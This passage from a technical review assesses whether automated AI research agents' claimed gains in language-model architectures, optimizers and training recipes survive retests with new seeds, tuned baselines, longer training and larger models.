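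The best design averaged 52.01 percent on the final benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a human design, was 0.34 points above it. All five new designs use gates to divide the work between several paths according to the text. In the best one, separate gates let local and long-range paths run at the same time.

Much of the winner's advantage was on the kinds of test used during the search. It beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests but by only 0.25 on the held-out ones. Across all five designs, the average gain was 0.77 points on the first group and 0.29 on the second. Some improvement therefore seems to carry over to new tests, but the headline figure probably overstates it.

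The search also provides rare evidence on whether novel designs succeed more often. Xu and colleagues classified 10.1 percent of all designs as novel and the rest as derived from research papers or the system's earlier trials. Of the 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, 6.6 percent were novel. These percentages imply that about 4 percent of novel designs beat DeltaNet, compared with about 6 percent of the others, even though the reward included innovativeness.

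This fits a version of the mixture model in which unusual changes do harm on average and the threshold is low. It is weak evidence about the very best designs, because only about seven novel designs succeeded, and success meant beating the baseline, which is much easier than being the best of several thousand.

The three stages span a roughly 6,500-fold range of compute, which would be wide enough to reveal a substantial change in the scaling exponent. But the number of tokens per parameter varied from 3 to 77, so the runs don't follow a single rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The reported benchmark gains don't show whether any design scaled better than DeltaNet.

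ASI-Evolve also searched for ways to clean training data. The reward was a language model's rating of the cleaned documents, so the agents got feedback without training a model on each candidate dataset. Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The cleaned data raised the average benchmark score from 40.17 to 44.13. The changes were mostly ordinary, such as removing duplicates and web formatting, but the gain was about four times that of the best architecture, though this comparison is rough because the tests and models differed. Changing the data can also change the loss floor E, and measurements at one size can't distinguish this from a change in A or α.

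### AIRA-Compose's claim of steeper scaling

By far the strongest evidence of a changed exponent comes from AIRA-Compose. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to arrange basic computational components into new architectures. The agents tested candidates with millions of parameters, and the best designs were then enlarged to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures, some of which were Transformers, while others combined Transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running memory through the text.

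At 1 billion parameters, the new designs consistently outperformed Llama 3.2, an open model family from Meta. One design, AIRAformer-C, scaled 54 percent faster than Llama 3.2 and 71 percent faster than the best Transformer found by Composer, an earlier search program. Another, AIRAhybrid-C, scaled 23 percent faster than Nemotron-2, a hybrid from Nvidia, and 37 percent faster than Composer's best hybrid.

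The paper's abstract presents these figures as properties of the models' scaling frontiers, but gives no exponents, confidence intervals or range of compute for them. The largest of the three large models has 8.6 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the number of tokens grew in proportion, the largest would use about 73 times as much compute, or slightly less than two orders of magnitude more.

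If "54% faster" means that AIRAformer-C's scaling exponent is 1.54 times Llama 3.2's, the gain grows as C^0.54, where C is AIRAformer-C's compute. The gain would then be about ten times larger for the largest of those models than for the smallest. The 54 percent increase in the exponent would also be larger than the increase from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, which was 39 percent in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

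Suppose that the loss floor is 1.9 and that Llama's loss falls from 2.60 at 350 million parameters to 2.35 at 3 billion. Over a 73-fold range of compute, the scaling exponent is then ln(0.70/0.45)/ln(73) ≈ 0.103. To scale 54 percent faster, a design that also started at 2.60 would need to reach about 2.25 at 3 billion parameters. That gap of 0.10 is too large to come from ordinary variation between seeds, but poor tuning could produce it if the baseline's learning rate became less suitable as the model grew.

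A design can also have a steeper slope because its loss is high at small sizes. In the same example, a loss of 2.79 at the small size and 2.35 at the large one would give the same 54 percent advantage, although the design doesn't beat Llama at either size. AIRAformer-C probably isn't such a case, given the results at 1 billion parameters, but assessing the claim still requires the losses at each size as well as the slopes.

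If both reported percentages are ratios of slopes, Composer's best Transformer scaled about 10 percent more slowly than Llama 3.2 (1.54/1.71 ≈ 0.90). Yet *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) reports that its new architectures consistently had lower validation loss than Llama at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters. Both can be true if Composer's design began well ahead and its advantage slowly shrank with scale. In that case, a search using small models would have found a design that works unusually well at small scale.

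The fit could also be very uncertain. A curve with three unknowns (E, A and α) can pass exactly through three points, so fitting it to only three model sizes leaves no error from which to judge the fit. Fixing E at a known value would help, but the estimated exponent would then depend on that value.

Selection may exaggerate the slopes further. The abstract highlights the C designs for scaling and the D designs for accuracy on downstream tasks, where AIRAformer-D and AIRAhybrid-D improved on Llama by 2.4 and 3.8 percent, respectively. If the C designs were chosen because their measured slopes were the steepest of the 14, those slopes are subject to the winner's curse, just as scores are.

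AIRA-Compose's claim of a changed exponent is therefore serious but not established. Training the new design and a separately tuned Llama at several more sizes, with repeated seeds, would be a strong test. If the difference survived, it would be a clear counterexample to Liu and Gore's hypothesis, and it would show that an automated search had found an exception even though its agents tested only very small models.

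Pepe and colleagues also ran AIRA-Design, in which 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and complete training programs. On two long-text tasks, the new mechanisms came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the best human results. On autoresearch's five-minute task, an agent improved a training program to reach 0.968 BPB, about 3 percent below the usual starting score and better than any previously published result.

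### Which finds change the slope

The searches differ greatly in what they can reveal about scaling:

| Search | Main kind of find | What the results show about scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Settings and repairs | The gain survived in a larger model, but could still depend on scale |
| Prime Intellect | Tuned and combined optimizer methods | Cannot be classified from one training target |
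| Ning and colleagues, Parameter Golf | Structural additions, compression, adaptation during evaluation | Cannot be classified from one size |
| Ning and colleagues, NanoChat | Faster code and more training tokens | Most of the gain used more compute |
| Ning and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Less validation and a shorter schedule | Cannot be classified from one accuracy target |
| ASI-Evolve | Gated attention designs and cleaner data | Cannot be classified from the benchmark gains |
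| AIRA-Compose | New arrangements of Transformer and Mamba layers | Claims a steeper slope |

Ordinary settings and repairs may well have similar effects at many sizes, but none of these searches has demonstrated a strictly scale-invariant gain. Autoresearch comes closest, but its evidence is one successful transfer.

These results support only part of the reply to the selection argument. Most accepted changes were small and familiar, but most searches never measured a scaling exponent, so the results don't show whether the changes left exponents unchanged.

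### How the edit space and time limit shape the finds

What an agent can find depends strongly on its edit space, the parts of the recipe it may change. Prime Intellect's agents could not discover a new attention layer because they could change only the optimizer and related settings. Autoresearch allows the agent to change the whole model but not the data preparation. If better data has been a major source of progress, the agent can't repeat much of that progress, however many trials it runs.

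Earlier methods of architecture search were even more restricted. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains that engineers had to list the allowed building blocks by hand for each new task. Language models can write code that goes beyond such a list. However, each proposal is close to an independent sample, so the models don't systematically test how design choices interact.

These interactions can make structural changes harder to find. Suppose a new attention layer improves performance by 3 percent if the learning rate is halved, but reduces it by 2 percent at the old rate. Halving the rate alone also hurts performance. A loop that tests one edit at a time will reject both. An agent can submit the two edits together, but it has to guess the right combination. With five plausible learning rates and five ways to set the initial weights, testing every combination for one new layer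 takes 25 trials, or about two hours at autoresearch's usual pace. A change to an existing setting usually needs only one or two trials.

The time limit also penalizes new components, which often run slowly because nobody has written efficient code for them. If a new layer processes tokens at 70 percent of the old speed, it uses only 70 percent as much compute before time runs out, so it needs a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.7, or 1.43×, to match the old score. A new learning rate avoids this penalty because it doesn't slow training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ASI-Evolve designs attention mechanisms but can't directly produce code optimized for the hardware, so its designs may not match the speed of the best human versions.

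Short trials also favor choices that help early in training and, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, exclude methods that need many updates. The same rules therefore favor incremental improvements and can favor settings that are best only at the training length used in the search. If such a search finds few successful structural changes, that is weak evidence that few exist.

Developers can widen a search by changing the agents' instructions, without changing which files the agents may edit. Karpathy deliberately kept autoresearch's default instructions minimal and expects users to improve them. In Ning and colleagues' 200-trial comparison on Parameter Golf, ten agents with specialist instructions produced proposals as varied as a set of about 135 equally common ideas, compared with about 41 for ten agents with identical instructions. The specialists also found 16 improvements, compared with 10,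 though their final bits per byte was only about 0.1 percent lower.

Memory made a larger difference. Specialist agents that could not read earlier results found only three improvements in 200 trials, and none in the last 125. Many of their proposals failed because they exceeded the evaluation time limit, which the other agents had learned about from the earlier results. Better instructions and memory made the search broader and more productive, but with the same task and time limit, it still found only combinations of known techniques.

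## Retests with new random seeds and tuned baselines

Most automated searches accept a change after a single training run, so a change may win because of a lucky seed or a poorly tuned starting recipe. Researchers can check for this by retraining both recipes with new seeds, tuning the old recipe as carefully as the new one, or having someone reimplement the winning idea from a description. Studies published in 2026 tried each of these checks, but only some of the studies trained language models.

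### How much results vary between seeds

adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, reports that some gains from one autoresearch session did not replicate in the next. Karpathy mentioned two examples. A 5 percent warmup of the learning rate did not reproduce, and changing the random seed to 137 no longer helped.

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, had tried several changes to a small language model. The best improved it by 2 percent and another by only 0.3 percent, so Thomas trained seven more models to measure the noise. Different initial weights changed the result considerably, while other randomness during training had little effect when the initial weights were the same. The initial weights were therefore the larger source of noise, and two different architectures can't share them.

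Larger models can give steadier results, depending on the measure. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short phase of training on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, this phase raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points across three seeds, while the baseline's score varied by 0.5 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a loss or a gain.

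Published ideas from human researchers have also fared poorly in retests. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard Transformer with 19 modified versions (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline), all with about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens. Three baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.21 points in average benchmark accuracy. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

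With 19 comparisons, some improvements could appear significant by chance, so Zhao and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying each p-value by 19. Two improvements remained significant, and one of those later failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Even the count of two may be too high, because the calculation treats the baseline's standard deviation as known, although it comes from only three runs. The best modification, a variant of attention called Softpick, also had three runs. A test that accounts for the small samples gives p = 0.0053 for Softpick, or 0.10 after the same correction.

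Zhao and colleagues used the same optimizer settings for every model, so some modifications may have underperformed only because those settings suited the baseline.

### Tuning both recipes

Shared settings can also favor the new recipe, as they did in Xin's retest of Muon-SW. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) introduced this variant of Muon, which changes how weight decay varies during training. At step t, ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by

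1 − η_t·λ

where η_t is the current learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Muon-SW multiplies them by

1 − η_t²·λ/η_max

where η_max is the highest learning rate in the run. The two formulas agree when the learning rate is at its peak. As it falls, Muon-SW weakens the decay faster. Under the schedule in Xin's main experiments, the variant applies 73 percent as much decay over the whole run. If the shared setting is too strong, the variant will therefore look better partly because it applies less decay.

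The shrinkage at each step depends on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay λ. Doubling the learning rate while keeping λ fixed also doubles the shrinkage, so a change in loss could come from either. Xin avoided this by varying the learning rate and the product separately. For each method, Xin trained models on a grid of values, fitted a quadratic surface to the losses, and took its lowest point as the best setting. If that point lay at the edge of the grid, Xin extended the grid.

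At the smallest size, the best product for ordinary Muon was about a fifth of the shared value, and the best for Muon-SW was about a quarter. Xin repeated the comparison at two larger sizes but varied only the product there. The table uses that simpler method throughout:

| Active parameters | Gap at shared setting (BPB) | Gap after tuning (BPB) | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
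| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

Tuning the learning rate as well reduced the smallest model's gap to 0.0026 BPB, 7 percent of the original gap, which corresponds to the 1.03× saving mentioned earlier. Muon-SW still did better in all four pairs of runs with matching seeds, so its remaining advantage is probably real.

The surviving share doubled partly because the untuned gap shrank. If that gap had stayed at 0.0350 BPB, the share at 15 million parameters would have been 15 percent instead of 21. The tuned gap grew by 0.0015 BPB, about twice the standard deviation that Xin measured between seeds at the smallest size. The evidence for this growth is only suggestive because the two larger sizes had one seed each.

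If the growth is real, Muon-SW has a small scale-dependent gain, which is the kind of exception expected under the selection argument. Loss falls more slowly as models grow, so a widening gap in BPB means the compute-equivalent gain grows even faster. In the untuned comparison, the gap narrows instead, because the loss caused by poor tuning fell from 0.031 to 0.019 BPB across the three sizes and hid the growth of the real advantage. A tuning error that changes with size can therefore alter the apparent slope of a scaling curve, or even the apparent direction of a trend.

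Errors in extrapolated settings also affect the comparison. When Xin predicted the best product at the third size from the two smaller ones, the predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, which worsened ordinary Muon's results by 0.0014 BPB and Muon-SW's by 0.0020 BPB. Using the predicted settings for both methods would reduce Muon-SW's advantage only from 0.0051 to 0.0045 BPB, because the errors mostly cancel. But tuning only Muon-SW would raise its apparent advantage to 0.0065 BPB, about twice the 0.0031 BPB that would result from tuning only the baseline.

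The reason for the advantage is still unclear. If the best settings compensated for Muon-SW's weaker decay, its best product would be 1.36 times the baseline's. Xin measured a ratio of 1.41, but the interval of 0.88 to 2.25 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Under another schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for much of the run, the same explanation predicted a ratio of 1.05, but Xin measured 0.29 and has no explanation for this result.

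The largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and its best settings lay outside the range that Xin tested for both methods. Xin planned a larger model but did not run it, and warns against extrapolating the trend. The study is therefore much better evidence that a tuning gap can be large than it is that Muon-SW becomes valuable at scale.

Other results suggest that the problem is common. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) compared 13 optimizer submissions on a set of training tasks. The best learning rates for different tasks often fell in ranges that didn't overlap. Muon also benefited much more from separate tuning for each task than NAdamW, an older optimizer, did, so a comparison at one default setting may understate how well Muon can perform.

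Small gains are especially likely to disappear when the baseline is better tuned. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one contestant cut the number of steps Muon needed from 3,325 to 3,250 just by improving its hyperparameters. That saving of about 2 percent is similar to the one agents found after some 10,000 runs in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

### How loops overstate their own progress

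Retesting a winner shows how much one selection overstated its gain. To see how this error builds up over many rounds, Hu and Tang followed whole runs of their instruction-rewriting loops. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set. They compared the final score with accuracy on separate items. They ran four combinations of model and task with eight seeds each and fixed their hypotheses in advance.

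The final instruction's score exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' questions, the 16-item loops showed a gain of 12.5 points, but true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The loop sometimes produced real gains even when it overstated them. On a question-classification task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's true gain was 13.7 points with a selection set of 16 items and 24.2 points with 256. On grade-school mathematics, a larger selection set did not clearly improve true gains.

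Starting from a good instruction made luck more important. In the first four runs on each of two tasks, loops with 16 items had reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0. Late stages of other searches are similar, because luck accounts for more of what the loop accepts when true gains shrink and the noise stays the same. *Rehearse* (2026) cites logs in which 70 percent of the changes proposed in the first two rounds improved the score, compared with 43 percent from the sixth round on. The average gain from the changes that improved the score fell from 3.6 to 0.3 percent.

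These percentages don't carry over to training recipes. A search for recipes can measure loss on a large sample of text, so the choice of test items adds little noise. Most of the noise comes from the seed, and more validation text doesn't reduce it. Training each candidate several times is the closest equivalent of a larger selection set.

Hu and Tang corrected the reported gain by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search with 16 items, removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remedy also applies to recipe searches, where researchers could retrain the first and last recipes with new seeds and measure both on unused text.

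### Finalists with new seeds

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, retested several finalists instead of only the winner. The study concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and searched for extra rewards that would help it solve puzzles with keys and doors. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates new candidates near earlier successes. The other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates and scored every one with three seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then scored the top three from each search again, with ten new seeds per task:

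| Search | Score during the search | Score with new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random finalist. The new seeds reversed that order.

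The winner's curse explains why the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell but not why the random finalists' scores rose, since those finalists were also the best of 120. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have been easier. If they raised all scores equally, the winner's curse lowered the CMA-ES finalists' scores by more than the table shows. Alternatively, the CMA-ES finalists may have had favorable seeds originally. Candidates in the same round shared seeds, and two of those three finalists came from one round.

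The reversal also didn't show which search was better. Metoyer chose one reward from each search and tested both with another 20 seeds. They showed no clear difference on the two original tasks, but on a new task the CMA-ES reward scored 0.457 and the random-search reward 0.298. Each search ran only once, which isn't enough to rank the methods because results can vary between runs. In *Rehearse*, five runs of the same basic search loop on a forecasting task reduced the error by 31 to 60 percent.

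Retesting with new seeds also doesn't show whether a result holds under new conditions. When Metoyer added an action that let the program collect its extra reward without solving the puzzle, the CMA-ES reward's score on one task fell from 0.829 to 0.136. New seeds could not have exposed this weakness because the original environment lacked that action.

The size of the drops is a poor guide to pretraining, because results in reinforcement learning often vary much more between seeds. But a recipe search could use the same design by retraining its best few recipes with new seeds.

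### The winning code and the idea behind it

A gain that survives new seeds may still depend on how an agent wrote the code. Engineers who want to use an idea in a much larger training run may have to rewrite it for a different program. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a gain survives such a rewrite.

The study used classifiers for tabular data. For each task, the researchers kept the descriptions of four ideas fixed, such as a rule for stopping training early, and had agents write five separate programs for each idea. They chose the idea with the best average score, then compared its best program with 12 new ones written from the same description. One group of agents had a strict limit on model calls, and the other could read and edit files in longer sessions.

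| Average gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Limited calls | Longer sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Same program, on the final test data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on the final test data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first row to the second includes the effects of a different data split and a different amount of training data. The drop to the third row measures the advantage of keeping the selected code. It was 0.38 points for agents with limited calls (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points for longer sessions (95 percent interval 0.05 to 1.12).

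A few tasks produced most of this advantage, and on the median task it was only 0.02 to 0.03 points. For the longer sessions, among programs that a language model judged faithful to the description, leaving out one task reduced the advantage from 0.33 to 0.01. The study's four main tests compared other ways of choosing an idea and found no clear differences. The evidence that an idea is less reliable than its best program is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from a field far from language-model training.

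The distinction between a program and the idea it implements probably matters more for structural changes than for tweaks. A new learning rate is just a number, whereas a description of a new attention layer leaves open its initial weights, numerical precision and position in the network. One successful program is good evidence for reusing that program, but a claim that the idea itself improves the scaling exponent needs several independent implementations.

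### Rules for accepting a change

Stricter acceptance rules reject more changes that only looked good by chance, but they can also reject real improvements. *PACE* (2026) compared several rules on small language-model agents that modified themselves. Under the rule that keeps any apparent improvement, an agent adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of these proved to be false improvements when checked with the agent's random sampling switched off. Agents using statistical tests adopted fewer than one change per run. The false improvements lowered the weakest agent's true accuracy by 4.9 points, but the strongest agent had no overall loss.

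*PACE* proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a balance of 1 and uses only items where the old and new versions give different results. On each such item, half the balance is bet on the new version, so the balance grows by half if the new version wins and shrinks by half if it loses. The test accepts the change when the balance reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false acceptance. For α = 0.05, the balance must reach 20.

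If the new version is no better, the expected amount of money never grows, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore check after every item and stop at any time. If each item were a pair of training runs, the test would accept a new recipe after eight wins in a row (1.5^8 ≈ 25.6) and would need more pairs if the recipe lost any. The 1 in 20 limit no longer holds if the experimenter chooses the best of several candidates before the test begins.

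Hu and Tang compared similar rules and found no reliable benefit over whole runs. On question classification with 16 items, requiring a standard significance test produced 7 and 12 points less true gain for the two models than keeping any improvement. Testing the winner on a second half of the data didn't help overall either. They suggest that a loop that reuses its test items may already be strict, because once it accepts a lucky version, later candidates have to beat an inflated score.

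The two results are compatible. A strict test is useful when there are few improvements left to find, as in *PACE*, but it misses large gains when the test set is too small to confirm them. Most remaining gains in a mature training recipe are small, so wrongly accepting a change matters more and missing an improvement matters less.

*record submissions*, a guide for the Parameter Golf contest, requires official records to improve loss by at least 0.005 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), with statistical evidence at the 1 percent significance level. Submissions that only make the code faster don't need the statistical evidence.

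Even a 1 percent significance level is too loose for a long search. If an agent tested 700 useless changes at that level, about seven would pass. For comparison, Karpathy's agent kept about 20 of roughly 700 changes. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5 percent, each test would need a level of about 0.007 percent. Detecting the same gain at that level takes less than three times as many runs as at 1 percent.

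Repeating only the doubtful cases takes less compute. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team of agents measured the noise between seeds and trained a second time whenever a gain was small enough to be luck. Starting from a recipe it had already improved, the team found seven more improvements to a small nanochat model, while a single autoresearch agent found none in 100 experiments. The team also shared results and criticized proposals before running them, so the second run may not explain its success, but the extra check didn't stop it from finding improvements. However, if the second run only has to show a gain again, a useless change will pass it about half the time.

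### Unverified changes in the next baseline

The retests weaken the claim that automated search often finds true exceptions to scaling laws. Selection often produces striking scores, and a poorly tuned baseline can produce a much larger apparent gain than seed noise alone. These errors can also affect later recipes, because the search loop builds each new recipe on those it has already accepted.

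In the Parameter Golf search, agents kept 36 changes that together lowered BPB by 0.0088, or about 0.00024 each. Xin measured seed noise of about 0.0010 BPB in very small models. If the noise in Parameter Golf were similar, detecting an average change at the 1 percent level would take about 180 runs with the change and 180 without it for an even chance of success. The combined gain from all 36 changes would be easy to verify because it would be about six times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

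A team can therefore know that a new recipe is better without knowing which parts made it better. For example, Karpathy's 24-layer test showed that about 20 changes together sped up a larger model, but several of them may have done nothing or slightly slowed it down.

A useless change does little direct harm. It becomes a problem if its effect grows with model size or training length, because the only reason to keep it was one lucky score and nobody knows when to remove it. Later searches also tune other settings around it, so removing it may hurt performance even though adding it never helped. The recipe could end up with settings that no one can explain, even if none of them is a real exception to a scaling law.

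People can also build up this kind of clutter, and the poor results of published modifications in Zhao and colleagues' study suggest that they sometimes do. An automated loop can accumulate it faster, but can also remove it easily. After a search, an agent could remove the smallest accepted changes as a group and retrain with several seeds. If the loss changed by no more than it normally varies between seeds, the team could leave out all of those changes and use the simpler recipe in its larger runs.

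## Retests with longer training and larger models

A gain that survives new seeds and a tuned baseline can still disappear in a full-scale run, which trains a much larger model for far longer than a search trial. Autoresearch's changes transferred from 12 to 24 layers, which was encouraging, but that was one case. Other studies that trained for longer or used larger models had mixed results.

### Six programs retrained for an hour

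In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen and colleagues ran searches that each minimized one resource, subject to a limit of 1.05 BPB and caps on other resources. When the target is training tokens, for example, the score is the number of tokens a program has used at the first validation check below 1.05 BPB, with checks every 30 seconds. The caps for this target are the reference program's own figures: 50.3 million parameters, 239.1 million FLOPs per token and 44 GiB of memory. The reference used 399 million tokens, and the best search cut that to 152 million. Any further improvement after a program passes the check does not affect its score.

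Chen and colleagues took two winning programs for each of three targets (training time, tokens and weight updates) and trained them from new random weights for 60 minutes instead of ten, alongside the reference. The savings below compare each program after 30 minutes with the reference at the same BPB.

| Search target | Search method | Saving in that resource | BPB after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
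| Training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Tokens | GEAR, an evolutionary search | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |
| Reference program | – | – | 0.9295 |

After 30 minutes and 1.004 billion tokens, the GEAR program reached 0.9593 BPB. The reference took about 47.6 minutes and 1.771 billion tokens to reach the same score. The four programs from the time and token searches stayed ahead of the reference until between minute 42 and minute 51, well past the ten-minute length of a search trial. By the end of the hour, the reference had overtaken all six programs.

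Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to learning rate schedules that suited short runs. A schedule usually lowers the learning rate toward the end of training, which lets the weights settle and reduces the loss quickly. Once the rate is close to zero, the model learns little more. The GEAR program's learning rate reached its floor of 2 percent after about 27 minutes. In the AutoScientists program for training time, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, and the BPB was 0.9647 at both 30 and 60 minutes.

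These times suggest that the searches fitted the schedules to the target as well as to the length of a trial. If a schedule stretches in proportion to the time limit, 24 minutes into a one-hour run corresponds to 4 minutes into a ten-minute run. AutoScientists' best time for reaching 1.05 BPB in the searches that used Claude Opus 5 was also 4 minutes. The search probably settled on a schedule that ended just as the model passed the check, since nothing after that affected the score.

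The schedules also make the 30-minute savings hard to interpret. Between minute 47.6 and minute 60, the reference improved by 0.030 BPB, more than twice as much as the GEAR program improved in its last half hour, probably because the reference's learning rate was still falling. The comparison was therefore between a program that had finished its schedule and one that was partway through. A reference with a 30-minute schedule would probably have done better at that point, so the 43.3 percent saving is likely an overestimate. The GEAR program might also have done better at 60 minutes with a 60-minute schedule. A fairer test would fit both schedules to the length of the run.

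The six programs are exceptions in a sense, because their results in short runs did not predict their results in long ones. But the cause is an ordinary setting that a researcher can find and change.

### A new search with the old ideas

The ideas in such programs may transfer better than the programs themselves. Chen and colleagues collected discoveries from their searches into a library for a new search, which aimed directly at lower BPB and trained each candidate for up to an hour. The agent could use, alter or ignore anything in the library.

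None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the reference, but 203 of the 249 in later rounds did. The best candidate had the same number of parameters as the reference and reached 0.9112 BPB, compared with the reference's 0.9295. At equal training FLOPs, its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the reference.

An early version of the design used a single shared table of value embeddings and redistributed capacity among the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. This lowered BPB to 0.9192. Further changes to how capacity varied with depth and to which layers received value embeddings lowered it to 0.9122, and more tuning lowered it to 0.9112. The best candidate also gave each layer two independent feed-forward blocks of half the width, but it scored almost the same as the tuned design without them. An earlier candidate with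 a similar-looking change, applying one block twice, scored 0.9349, which was worse than the reference.

The total improvement of 0.018 BPB is much larger than the seed noise Xin measured in very small models, and too many candidates beat the reference for luck to be a good explanation. Part of the improvement may still come from unequal tuning, because the search could choose a lower weight decay or a different way of reducing the learning rate to suit one-hour runs, while the reference stayed fixed. The two best candidates differed by only 0.000008 BPB with one run each, so their order is not meaningful.

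This result shows that ideas from ten-minute trials can be useful when another search adapts them to longer runs. It doesn't show that recipes transfer beyond the search horizon, because the new search and the final comparison both used one-hour runs. Adapting the ideas could take up to 305 hours of training for the 305 valid candidates, whereas one of the original searches, with 100 ten-minute trials, needed less than 17.

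### Optimizers in larger models

A gain can also disappear in larger models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter).

Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Weak baselines explained much of the claimed speedup. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned every optimizer one hyperparameter at a time, repeating this until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. At larger sizes, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed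 with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted those values from curves fitted to 12 smaller cases.

After this tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the tokens needed to reach the same loss. The best optimizers' speedup, including Muon's, fell from 1.4× in the smallest models to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. In the longest runs at that size, Muon's average benchmark score was 66.98 percent and AdamW's was 67.15 percent. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

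An earlier automated program search found the optimizer Lion, and the researchers who ran the search reported that Lion outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks. In the benchmark, Lion was at most about 5 percent slower than AdamW, but it fell further behind as models grew.

Optimizer rankings also changed during training. As the learning rate fell, the loss curves sometimes crossed several times, so anyone who compared optimizers at an intermediate checkpoint could pick the wrong one. The 30-minute comparisons in *Auto-Research Arena* have the same weakness.

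The shrinking gain seems to conflict with the evidence above that Muon saves about 40 percent at every scale. How researchers scale the hyperparameters may explain the difference. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers derived rules for adjusting the learning rate to the model's width and depth, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With incorrect rules, the advantage vanished quickly as models grew.

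Small errors in settings such as weight decay can greatly change estimated compute because the scaling exponent is small. Qiu and colleagues note that, with an exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to about a 40 percent change in estimated compute. In the optimizer benchmark, the researchers retuned only the learning rate when they trained larger models with Muon, so the weight decay may have been wrong for the largest ones.

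Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, also associate the shrinking gains with constant weight decay. They replace it with a method called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix W fixed:

W_new = R·norm(W − η·R·norm(u))

Here u is the optimizer's update, η is the learning rate, and R is the size of W at the start of training. A matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and norm rescales a matrix to size 1. Each step changes the direction of the weights by an amount that depends directly on η, so there is no weight decay to tune.

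At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, compared with about 1.1 times for ordinary Muon, and the gain grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, its loss after 159 billion tokens was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for both of these 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so part of the difference could be due to better tuning of one run.

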